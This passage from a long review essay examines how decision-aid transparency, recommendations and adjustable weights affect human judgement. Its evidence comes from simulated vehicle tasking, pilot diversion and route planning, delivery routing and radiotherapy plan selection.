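In 20 practice missions before they used the aid, participants chose correctly 82–84% of the time and took about 14 seconds per mission. With the plain display, the aid saved them two or three seconds but did not make them more accurate. The comparison is rough because people improve with practice, but it suggests that the aid improved accuracy only when participants could see how it reached its advice.

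### An aid that states its confidence

For 67 of the 131 participants, the aid also labeled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers explained that these labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched the aid's accuracy. In each set of 100 missions, the aid was right on 45 of 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of 50 somewhat confident ones.

When a label showed that the aid was only somewhat confident, participants rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted less of its right advice (87% compared with 91%), took longer and reported more workload. The labels changed how readily participants accepted advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. The group that saw the labels did no better than the group that did not, and the labels did not increase the benefit of the fuller display.

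A different result was unlikely. On the highly confident missions, participants chose correctly about 44 times in 50, and accepting every recommendation would have given them 45. If they had done that and judged the other missions as they did, they would have gained less than one correct mission in 100. On the somewhat confident missions, their own judgement helped, because they got about 41 right and accepting every recommendation would have given them 30.

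An aid's stated confidence helps operators more when it is sometimes very low. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft compare their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to make decisions about icing. When that aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all such advice, and some did. That strategy would not work well for advice that is right 60% of the time. Stated confidence may also matter more when operators have other work and must choose which recommendations to check.

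### Where earlier experiments agree

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports the experiment that most of this work builds on. Participants commanded a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent offered a first and a second choice of plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Performance and trust rose with each level of explanation, while response time and workload did not.

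In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) used a similar agent for defending a base, and participants again used its advice more accurately when they had more explanation. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Agent Transparency* (2016), which summarizes two interfaces built on the Army's scheme, reports that participants' trust also matched the agent's abilities better as transparency increased.

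The Australian results are more mixed. In a 2021 experiment, Bhaskara and colleagues found that with more transparency, participants rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found that more transparency did not improve accuracy, and that participants checked the advice less often when they had more explanation. Participants rejected more of the wrong advice when a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

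The later experiments used the two-vehicle task. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people did the task. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024) added time pressure. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants also received a prompt to check the display when their trust did not suit the aid's performance. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose how much explanation to see.

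| Effect of more explanation | Accuracy | Decision time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues (2016) | better | same | same | higher |
| Gegoff and colleagues (2023) | better | faster | lower | same |
| Tatasciore and Loft (2024) | better | – | same | higher |
| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) | better | faster | lower | higher |
| *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) | better | faster | lower | higher |
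| Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) | same | faster | – | – |

NASA's ground operators decided more slowly when they had a factor table and sliders, whereas these participants took no longer, or decided faster. Gegoff and colleagues credit the icons and graphs, which people read faster than text. Choosing between two vehicles is also much simpler than finding an airport for an airliner in trouble.

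A fuller display saves a second or so per decision, but it does not seem to protect the accuracy of operators in a hurry. Tatasciore and colleagues, reviewing their group's earlier work, report that greater transparency did not offset the accuracy lost to time pressure or a second task. A graph can speed up decisions when operators have time, but they can still leave it unread or half read when they are hurried.

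It is harder to explain why the group's 2025 experiment found no gain. The experiment switched between plain and fuller displays from one mission to the next, and it gave participants six seconds to study the map and the weights at the start of each. This may have helped them work out their own answers, leaving less for the explanation to add. When the researchers combined the results of their experiments on this task, the fuller display improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload.

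### How a reason exposes a mistake

A reason helps an operator catch bad advice when the operator can check that reason against something the aid ignored. In the invented rain mission, this check has five steps.

1. The aid recommends vehicle 1. Its graph gives an arrival time of 20 minutes, with no rain symbol above the bar.
2. The operator looks at the map, which shows rain on vehicle 1's path.
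3. The operator notices the mismatch and corrects the arrival time to 28 minutes.
4. The operator works out whether the correction matters. Vehicle 2 would arrive in 24 minutes, so it wins on time as well as detection.
5. The operator sends vehicle 2.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. If the rain had added only three minutes, vehicle 1 would still have arrived first, and the aid's advice would have been right despite the mistake. The Australian researchers planted such harmless errors in a tenth of the missions in which the advice was right, so that participants could not simply reject every recommendation that contained an error.

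The fuller display lets the operator look for a difference between two pictures instead of calculating everything from the map, which is probably why decisions got faster. It should also have made wrong advice easier to reject, but rejection rates barely changed. Some participants may have spotted the missing symbol while others saw a neat graph with the winning bars outlined in green and looked no further, so that the two effects cancelled out. Alternatively, participants may already have been able to catch the easy errors without help, and the rest were hard to see with either display. Average rejection rates can't distinguish these explanations, but eye-tracking data might.

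### Where the check fails

Operators may stop checking an aid's advice when it is usually right. Gegoff and colleagues compared an aid that gave accurate information on 65% of missions with one that did so on 90%. Participants saw either the aid's final scores alone or the scores with the working behind them. Those who saw the working rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations and 65% of the more reliable aid's. Seeing the working made no difference to how often participants rejected the more reliable aid's wrong recommendations, since those who saw only the scores rejected 67%.

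This evidence for misuse is weaker than it appears. The more reliable aid made at most 12 errors in each participant's 120 missions, and some of those errors were harmless. The overall test for an interaction between reliability and transparency was also not significant.

Gegoff and colleagues found better evidence that seeing the aid's working reduces disuse. Participants who saw only the scores did worse with the less reliable aid, while those who saw the working did equally well with both. But an acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, which is hard without seeing the working. Part of the gain may therefore come from participants spotting more of the errors that didn't make the advice wrong, rather than accepting right advice more often.

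An operator may also check an agent's reasoning and still be unable to tell whether its advice is right. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (2016), an agent suggested route changes for a convoy and revealed its reasoning at one of three levels. The highest level added ambiguous information, which increased participants' effort and complacency. Operators can't tell what to correct from an ambiguous reason, as they can from a missing rain symbol.

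The check can fail even when the operator knows the missing fact. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 752 people who had information relevant to accepting or overriding an AI's recommendation. When participants saw the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, they trusted and agreed with the AI more and made less use of what only they knew.

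Mercado and colleagues set up a similar situation, with facts from outside the agent's calculation, and explanation improved performance. The form of the explanation may account for some of the difference in results. A graph with a place for each condition shows a gap when the aid has missed one, but a written argument can read smoothly whatever it leaves out. The participants also had to use their knowledge differently. An intelligence report that contradicts a plan gives a clear reason to reject it, while a person's own knowledge of the situation may be harder to weigh against a confidently worded argument. Nobody has tested either possibility by giving the same people both kinds of display.

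Letting operators ask for the explanation did not make them more accurate than either fixed display did, although Tatasciore and colleagues thought people would read the fuller display more carefully if they had chosen to see it. Participants chose it on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when the mission seemed difficult, but not when the stakes were higher. Difficulty is an uncertain guide to when an explanation is needed, because the aid can overlook rain in a mission that seems easy, and the operator learns of the omission only by looking.

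Operators also need a second source of information to check the aid's recommendations. A map that drew on the aid's own data would have repeated its mistake, as with NASA's factor table. Participants in these experiments always had correct information somewhere on the screen, but operators at work may not. Without it, a detailed explanation of a wrong recommendation can only reassure them.

### Learning how often, but not when

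Operators might learn the aid's weaknesses from experience, since participants in the two-vehicle experiments were told the result after each mission. Gegoff and colleagues did not tell participants exactly how reliable the aid was, but participants evidently learned how often it was right, because their trust ratings followed its reliability closely, at 3.14 out of 5 for the better aid and 2.30 for the worse one. Seeing the aid's working made no difference to their trust.

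Knowing when the advice is wrong is a separate skill. Participants in the 2024 experiment got feedback on all 200 missions and still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report averages for whole blocks of 100 missions, which could hide some improvement within each block. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* tested more pointed feedback, which asked people whose trust was inappropriate to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback didn't tell them which bar was wrong, and it did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of the fuller display.

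Operators might learn an aid's errors more easily if those errors followed a pattern, for example if the aid always underestimated the effect of rain on boats. Feedback could then teach them which recommendations to check, unlike a general success rate.

### Reviews and a count of claims

Larger collections of studies support the benefit of transparency, and some contain the same warning. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports the results of a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which separated routine work from cases where the automation failed. The figures are effect sizes, where about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

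| Effect of more transparency | Routine work | Automation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors whether the automation worked or failed. When the automation failed, though, transparency reduced errors by less than half as much and increased dependence the most. Similarly, in the two-vehicle results, a fuller display helped people accept right advice much more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

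Short also describes a 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues, who found that transparency improved performance overall, though more transparency was not always better. Several studies showed no gain in accuracy, and none showed a significant loss. The absence of significant losses seems to conflict with the lower sensitivity found in the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, but the review may have classified that experiment differently or left it out.

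In Short's own experiments, with 208 and 163 people, participants decided whether to close a school based on snowfall forecasts that were right 70% or 90% of the time. Sometimes they also saw the raw data behind the forecast. The data tended to help more when the forecasts were less reliable, and participants relied too little on the highly reliable ones. The students in the 2024 experiment made the same mistake when they second-guessed the highly confident advice.

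Designers commonly expect transparency to produce the right level of trust. About 52% of the articles covered by *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) tried to achieve this by making the system more transparent. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong et al., 2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers and link them in a searchable graph. The most common relationship in the graph was the effect of transparency on trust, with 121 claims from 116 papers. Support for the expectation varies with the kind of study.

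| Claims that transparency affects trust | Trust rose | Trust fell | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled observations | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| Controlled experiments | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Trust rose in 91% of the uncontrolled claims but only 57% of the controlled ones. This is likely in part because many uncontrolled studies ask the same people how transparent a system is and how much they trust it, and someone who likes a system tends to rate it highly on both. In an experiment, the researcher decides who sees the explanation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues caution that the counts don't estimate the size of the effect or explain the gap, and that one paper can supply several claims. There are also only 14 controlled claims, and some of the six null results may come from experiments too small to detect an effect.

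The count is about trust, which is not the outcome that matters most for an operator. One study in the graph, by Ha and colleagues, found that varying transparency across four levels made no significant difference to trust when people explored data with an AI's suggestions. Participants still used more suggestions in the harder task, where the suggestions were less accurate.

### What drone-traffic operators say they want

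Researchers can survey the people who would use an explanation instead of testing how it affects decisions. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) surveyed 12 air traffic controllers and 12 drone experts from Europe and China about a future system that would guide drones around an airport and reroute them to avoid crewed aircraft. A person would supervise the system, because drone traffic would be too dense to control by hand.

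Zou and Borst sort the information that such a system could display into three kinds.

- Operational transparency covers the new route, its purpose and its expected outcome, such as how close the drone will come to an aircraft.
- Engineering transparency covers how the algorithm found the route, including the alternatives it explored and the cost it assigned to each.
- Domain transparency lies between the two and covers the limits that apply to any route, such as battery range, wind and the required distance from other aircraft.

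They designed 20 display elements from this taxonomy. Participants rated how useful each would be in three situations: one drone in conflict with a landing aircraft, the same conflict with an automation failure, and many drones at once. Participants also sorted the elements into groups, which nearly matched the three kinds.

Participants considered transparency essential, above all when the automation failed. In normal operation they generally preferred operational to engineering information. Zou and Borst describe similar preferences in earlier European research. In the ARTIMATION project, controllers under time pressure favoured the simplest display, which showed only the proposed solution and instructions for carrying it out. They thought explanations would be most useful in training, and wanted them hidden by default in real operations. In another project, MAHALO, controllers accepted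 advice adapted to their own preferences more readily than advice with explanations.

Participants gave opinions about hypothetical situations, and nobody measured whether the elements they preferred would have helped them catch an error. When Zou and Borst showed participants pictures of the elements and asked for new ratings, they kept the questionnaire short by leaving out the failure scenario, in which participants had wanted transparency most.

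The preference for engineering detail only during a failure makes sense if the operator knows that a failure is happening. In the two-vehicle task, a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one until someone compares the aid's calculations with the map. Much of the fuller display in that task was engineering information in Zou and Borst's terms, since it showed how the aid had reached its scores. Hiding this information until the operator asks for it would work well for an obvious error, such as a route through a closed area, but if the aid had overlooked a condition, the operator would have no reason to ask. Domain information, such as wind and battery range, may be better suited to permanent display because operators can use it to judge a route without studying the algorithm.

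## Diversion and route advice that leaves something out

Participants who chose between two vehicles could catch the aid's mistakes because their map showed the rain that the aid had left out. A pilot who has to divert may need a fact that appears nowhere on the screen, such as how many other aircraft are heading for the same airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested a diversion aid with this kind of gap on 32 professional pilots from four German airlines.

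The pilots had a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each sat alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with the aid on a tablet beside it. They thought aloud and announced which airport they would divert to, but did not have to fly there.

### One table, four versions

Every version of the aid had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, facilities, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each version.

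- The baseline version showed the table only once an emergency had begun, and pilots sorted and read it for themselves.
- The recommendation version ranked the airports for the type of emergency the pilot had selected and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red cells showed where an airport barely met a criterion, such as a minimum amount of fuel, or missed it.
- The continuous version showed the table throughout normal flight, with colours marking possible problems such as a wet runway. In an emergency the colours changed to suit it, so that a 16-knot crosswind might turn red after an engine failure. This version never ranked or recommended an airport.
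- The combined version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The ranking used a weighted sum that the researchers had tuned by hand. An airport's score fell more for missing a criterion than it rose for exceeding it. Pilots who received recommendations could relax a criterion or remove it, and removing it effectively set its weight to zero, but the table did not show the weights.

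Zhang and colleagues expected that a recommendation would make pilots reason backwards, starting from the proposed airport and checking it, while continuous support would help them reason forwards, from the situation to their own choice.

### The airport that filled up

All 32 pilots faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva for London. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sound choice meant to earn some trust, and 30 pilots went there.

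In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this advice, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred to land in Faro or return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer than Faro. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose it too, so the advice can't explain the agreement.

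The third flight was about an hour from Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The aid ranked Hanover first because it is Hamburg's usual alternate and has good ground links for passengers, but it did not factor in traffic. Other flights to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and when this happened to a real crew, Hanover filled up.

The researchers told pilots beforehand that the aid considered only what the table showed, and encouraged them to consult anyone they would contact on a real flight. Pilots who asked about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room, while those who asked what their airline wanted were told it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

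| Pilots, out of 8 | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gave traffic as a reason against Hanover | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Only the rise with recommendations alone was statistically significant compared with the baseline (p = 0.02). Zhang and colleagues tested three versions against that baseline, and correcting for this would lower the usual threshold to about 0.017, which the result narrowly misses. The result is strongly suggestive, but the sample was small.

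As the bottom row of the table shows, pilots with the combined version named traffic as often as the baseline pilots did. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover without mentioning traffic, because Berlin was closer and they never examined Hanover in depth. Counting choices therefore overstates how well pilots without support spotted the missing fact.

Three of the eight pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. Two of these three thought of traffic, and none of the other five did. This fits the idea that forward reasoning helps pilots consider things the aid leaves out, although pilots who think independently may be more likely to think of traffic anyway.

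Half of the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover even though nothing on their screens recommended it, probably because the aid marked Berlin's runway red. The runway was slightly wet, which pilots considered harmless. Baseline pilots, who saw the same fact without the colour, dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. One pilot with continuous support looked at Hanover because of the marking and said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." An aid without a ranking can still steer people if its designer sets a threshold in the wrong place.

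### When the advice saved time

In the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds sooner than baseline pilots when they had recommendations, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support, and 119 seconds sooner with both, though the 85-second gain is uncertain (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, but this evidence is also weak (p = 0.073). Baseline pilots were about as fast as those with only one kind of support. Decision times for the Hamburg flight did not differ reliably, perhaps because there was no time pressure.

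Recommendations alone were never reliably faster than continuous support, since pilots spent the time they saved on checking the advice. In the medical emergency, the combined version avoided some of that checking. Many pilots had already picked Casablanca during normal flight as the place to go if something urgent happened. When the aid then recommended it, six of the eight pilots in the combined group felt that it confirmed their own thinking.

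Preparation helped pilots only when they had prepared for the kind of emergency that occurred. On the way to Hamburg, they had planned for an urgent landing nearby, but then their destination closed and they needed a convenient airport close to it. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft's position had changed and their earlier plans were out of date.

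### How an early suggestion narrows the search

Recorded comments from an older experiment show in more detail how a suggestion affects a pilot's thinking. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four flights with storms ahead. Ten pilots had a tool for sketching routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as each case began.

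On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program automatically suggested a bad route. The route ran east, between two severe storm cells, because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and the two cells could have grown together. One of the ten pilots who sketched routes chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten who could ask for a route and four of the ten who received one automatically. With only ten pilots in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

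The pilots who accepted the poor route had done more than obey the computer. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them plotted a western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then returned to the computer's eastern route, which they treated as the default and did not test as hard. One of them said afterwards that the western route would have been better.

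On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, the tools also affected which facts pilots noticed. Pilots who sketched had to choose each waypoint, so they zoomed in on a place where one path ran close to the forecast storm. Six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm, and their comments show that they wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the computer's route on the national map, where it seemed clear of the storm, and 18 of the 20 accepted it. Either route was reasonable, but the San Antonio flight required pilots to question the forecast as these six did.

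Layton and colleagues considered "overreliance" too shallow a label for this behaviour, because it doesn't help a designer decide what to change. They proposed that the computer offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They also warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

Some pilots also chose worse routes when the computer made no suggestions. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, near Chicago, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the ten had not looked at the winds. Of the 20 pilots whose computer could find a route, 19 went north. People working alone also leave things out, and the computer's routes were good in three of the study's four cases.

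The 27 dispatchers in Smith's *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) were open to the same influence as the 30 pilots. A suggestion that arrived early in a person's own assessment affected how they judged the situation and compared the alternatives, and a poor suggestion could strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

### Following advice that is visibly wrong

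In another experiment, helicopter pilots had the missing facts on their screens. For *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (2022), Friesen, Borst and colleagues had eight pilots fly around storms in a simulator at Delft University of Technology, using three versions of a map.

- The plain map showed the helicopter, the targets and the storms.
- The advisory map added one suggested route, the shortest safe one with a single turn.
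- The constraint map shaded every place where a single turn would give a safe route, with rings showing how many extra kilometres each would cost. The pilot chose the turning point.

The researchers built two situations that the algorithm could not handle. In one, the shortest route passed through a gap between two storms and needed two turns, but the algorithm planned only one turn. In the other, the algorithm did not account for a new storm that appeared on the map, so its suggested route ran straight through the storm.

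| Pilots who chose the best route, out of 8 | Plain map | Advisory map | Constraint map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two storms | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New storm | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The difference in the top row is statistically significant, but the one in the bottom row is not after correction for multiple tests. The advisory map showed everything on the plain map plus a route, so in the first situation adding the route made the pilots' choices worse.

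The poor choices around the new storm are harder to explain as misplaced trust, since pilots could see that the suggested route crossed it. No pilot flew into the storm, but the four who chose badly went round it on the side the suggestion had taken, although the other side was now shorter. Friesen and colleagues suspect that pilots started from the old route and looked for the smallest change that would make it safe. Three of seven pilots with the advisory map also overestimated how far their fuel would take them in this situation, compared with one with the constraint map and none with the plain map, though that difference may be due to chance.

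The pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory map overall, and kept rating it highly even when its route was plainly wrong. They found the constraint map hard to learn, and one said "you must calculate and do too much". Few noticed that their decisions were worse with the advisory map, particularly where they had missed the gap. Pilots' preferences are a poor way to find this kind of fault, because a pilot who never sees the better route has no reason to blame the display.

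In all these experiments, the suggestion affected pilots before they judged whether it was right. Without a suggestion, a pilot has to list possible destinations and find out what matters about each. With one, the pilot has the easier task of checking whether anything is wrong with it, and does so mostly from the facts on display. The table had no column for traffic, so no cell could turn red to show the traffic at Hanover. NASA's diversion planner at least prompted pilots to look at other airports when it gave its own choice a low chance of success, but Hanover looked good on the factors the aid scored.

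### Distrust did not repair the plans

Lower trust may not undo the effect of a suggestion that works by directing attention. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, tested this with 247 people recruited online, who checked a computer's plans for sending delivery trucks to different regions. Each truck could cover two or three neighbouring regions, and participants aimed to earn as much as possible. They worked through four maps, each with a plan from a different simulated aid, and could revise the plan before submitting it. The plans would earn 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total.

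Participants trusted the perfect aid more than the worst one, and their rankings of the aids followed the aids' accuracy. Even so, their own plans were significantly worse whenever the aid was less than perfect. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the aid's answer even when they knew it was flawed.

Anchoring may explain the lower scores, but the experiment can't establish that. Even someone free of anchoring would score lower with a poor plan than with a perfect one, because they would have to find and fix the errors instead of just leaving the plan alone. The experiment needed a group who planned from scratch, to show whether a bad plan leaves people worse off than no plan.

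Checking the plans seems to have added little. Participants' average accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 76.9% across the maps. Accepting every plan unchanged would have averaged 70%, if each quality of plan came up equally often and the two scales match. The aid's accuracy also had a small effect, which faded with practice. It explained 3–4% of the variation in participants' accuracy on the first two maps and had no reliable effect on the last two.

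People who described themselves as familiar with algorithms or route planning trusted the aids more and did worse. The participants were not professional dispatchers, so this finding is better evidence about confidence than about expertise.

### Which explanation people understood

Before the task, Frame and colleagues gave each participant either no explanation of how the aids worked or one of three: a short text, a flowchart of the calculation, or example tables with notes. Afterwards, all participants compared the three explanations.

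| | Short text | Flowchart | Annotated tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 40.1% | 32.0% | 27.9% |
| Understanding, from −3 to +3 | 1.77 | 1.21 | 1.64 |
| Favoured in written comments | 32.4% | 27.1% | 39.7% |

Participants ranked the text highest and rated it the easiest to understand, but the tables came first when they described their preference in their own words. The flowchart was the hardest to understand. According to the abstract, participants trusted the text most, but the article gives no trust figures for the separate explanations. Frame and colleagues recommend a step-by-step explanation with a visual display, and a shorter text for operators under time pressure, though their participants had no time limit.

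These preferences concern explanations of the aid's general method, which were the same whether its plan was perfect or poor. A dispatcher can't learn from such an explanation that tonight's plan has a mistake, and the article does not report whether any of the three helped people find mistakes.

Time also mattered in two experiments on routing naval ships. Macesker, Pattipati and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Validation of a Multi-objective Planning Decision Support System for Ship Routing*, first compared several kinds of graphical display and then varied the time pressure. A mixture of tables and graphics reduced participants' mental load, but only when they had enough time to decide. A display that helps someone plan a voyage the evening before may therefore not help an officer who has a minute to reroute.

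The ship-routing participants also gave a lot of weight to features that the planning algorithm included only indirectly, through its costs. When they chose among routes that each involved some trade-off, the rule that best described their choices changed from one scenario to the next, so no fixed set of weights could have matched all their choices. The routing algorithm did reflect a little of what people cared about, whereas the Hanover ranking left traffic out entirely.

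### Could weights have supplied the missing fact?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the diversion aid had scored Hanover at 0.80 and Berlin at 0.70. If the designers had included traffic as a factor with weight w, the other weights would have shrunk proportionally by a factor of 1 − w. With a traffic score of 0 for Hanover and 1 for Berlin, the totals would be 0.80 × (1 − w) and 0.70 × (1 − w) + w, so Berlin would lead if w exceeded about 0.09. Even a minor traffic factor would therefore have changed the advice, but leaving traffic out gives it a weight of zero, and the operator has no slider to raise it.

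Giving more weight to flying time might still have put Berlin first, because it was closer. Berlin was the right choice, but the tool would have recommended it for the wrong reason, and the same setting could distort the next recommendation. A pilot who knew that Hanover was filling up could choose Berlin from the table without changing the weights, and a pilot who had not thought of traffic had no reason to change them.

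Adjustable settings can mislead when the calculation leaves out something important, as on the San Antonio flight. The strictest settings, no turbulence and no rain, produced the eastern route between the storms. Pilots who allowed light turbulence and light rain got the better western route. Asking for the smoothest flight therefore led to the more dangerous route, because the program could not represent uncertainty in the forecast. Changing the weights could not have solved the helicopter pilots' problem either, because the algorithm did not consider the two-turn route.

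Zhang and colleagues observed pilots editing the criteria in five of the 48 decisions made with recommendations. Some did so because their favoured airport was missing from the list. They relaxed a criterion until the airport appeared, and took that as confirmation. NASA's ratings could not show whether its operators had used their sliders in this way. Settings may still help indirectly, by making a pilot think. One pilot could not get the aid to recommend his choice however he changed the criteria, and this made him reconsider.

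In the interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid took into account, for example whether the flying time included the approach. Only four asked about the weights, and only three asked why the aid had recommended a particular airport. Thirty said the main benefit was having so much information in one place. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them, while 11 rejected them. One pilot in the combined group described the risk as "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover".

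Several pilots wanted to enter their own criteria before seeing any recommendation, and others wanted the aid to show its choice only after they had made theirs. One compared this to a captain who avoids giving an opinion first so that the first officer will speak freely. Another proposed an empty column that pilots could fill in. A pilot who had heard about the queue at Hanover could enter it there, and the ranking could then include it, preferably as a limit that excludes a full airport.

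An empty column would still help only if the pilot thought of traffic. The general warning that the aid considered only what was in the table did not prompt enough pilots to think of it, since six of the eight given recommendations alone chose Hanover after hearing the warning. A note beside the recommendation, such as "traffic at Hanover not checked", would show the pilot the gap at the moment of decision. Designers could write such a note for any factor they knowingly left out, but not for those they overlooked.

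## Choosing between radiotherapy plans with sliders

Pilots in the NASA and German experiments encountered adjustable weights during simulated emergencies. Radiotherapy planners use sliders to choose between radiation treatment plans for real cancer patients, and can spend half an hour on one case.

Radiotherapy machines aim beams at a tumour from several directions. The beams pass through healthy tissue, and the dose fades gradually beyond the tumour's edge, so nearby organs always receive some of it. A higher dose to the tumour makes a cure more likely, but a higher dose to the organs raises the risk of side effects, such as rectal bleeding after treatment for prostate cancer or trouble swallowing after treatment for throat cancer. A course of treatment for prostate cancer often delivers 60 to 80 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose.

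A planner, usually a dosimetrist or medical physicist, designs the treatment, and a physician approves it. According to *Multi-criteria optimization methods in radiation therapy planning* (Craft, 2013), a typical problem involves about 10,000 adjustable beam intensities and about a million small cubes of the patient's body that each receive their own dose. Nobody could set all that by hand, so software does the calculation.

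### Changing weights and waiting

In the older method, the planner lists goals for the tumour and each organ, and gives each goal a weight. The software finds the beam intensities with the lowest weighted sum of penalties for missing them. The planner looks at the resulting dose, changes some weights and runs the calculation again.

The weights are hard to use because they multiply penalties with no clear medical meaning, such as the sum of squared deviations from the prescribed dose. Doubling the weight on the rectum might barely change its dose or cut it sharply, depending on where the rectum lies and on all the other weights. *Automatic Treatment Planning for Radiation Therapy* (2024) describes the effect of such changes as "not always intuitive", so the work is slow and the result depends on the planner's experience.

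The physician then asks for changes, and the planner starts again. According to Craft, this repeats until the plan is satisfactory or time runs out. Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017) point out in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians* that the physician often first sees the dose at approval, after the planner has already settled many compromises. A physician may accept a plan because it meets the prescribed limits, without learning that a better compromise was available.

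### Computing the plans in advance

In multicriteria optimisation, the software first computes many plans, and the planner or physician then chooses among them. Each plan is Pareto optimal, meaning that no goal can be improved without making another worse. The full set of such plans is called the Pareto surface.

1. The planner sets constraints that no plan may break, such as a maximum dose to the spinal cord, and a list of goals to trade against each other. If the constraints are too tight, no plan exists. If they are too loose, the software wastes effort on plans that nobody would use.
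2. The software computes a spread of plans, for instance by running the optimisation with many different weights. Eclipse, a commercial system, computes 3n + 1 plans for n goals, so ten goals need 31 plans.
3. The screen shows a slider for each goal beside a picture of the dose. Moving a slider blends the computed plans, and the picture changes at once.
4. The user can lock a goal at an acceptable level. The other sliders then move only as far as that level allows.
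5. The software converts the chosen blend into instructions for the treatment machine and calculates the final dose.

Suppose a plan for prostate cancer has two goals: a high minimum dose across the tumour and a low average dose to the rectum.

| | Lowest dose in the tumour | Average dose to the rectum |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 68 Gy | 40 Gy |
| Plan B | 67 Gy | 30 Gy |
| Plan C | 62 Gy | 24 Gy |

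A physician starts at plan A and moves the rectum slider halfway towards plan B. The software averages the two plans' beam intensities. Because doses add up, every point in the body receives the average of its doses under A and B, and the rectum's mean dose is exactly 35 Gy. The lowest dose in the tumour is at least 67.5 Gy, and may be slightly higher because the lowest doses in A and B may fall at different points.

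Moving from A to B lowers the minimum tumour dose by 1 Gy and the rectal dose by 10 Gy. Moving from B to C lowers them by a further 5 Gy and 6 Gy. Many physicians would stop near B, though one whose patient already had bowel disease might go further. A planner working by trial and error could have stopped at A because it met the limits.

A blend is approximate, so a fresh calculation might find a slightly better plan at the same rectum dose, but computing more plans in advance narrows the difference. The Pareto surface for goals like these two has no dents, so the weighted sum does not miss balanced options as it can with a short list of airports.

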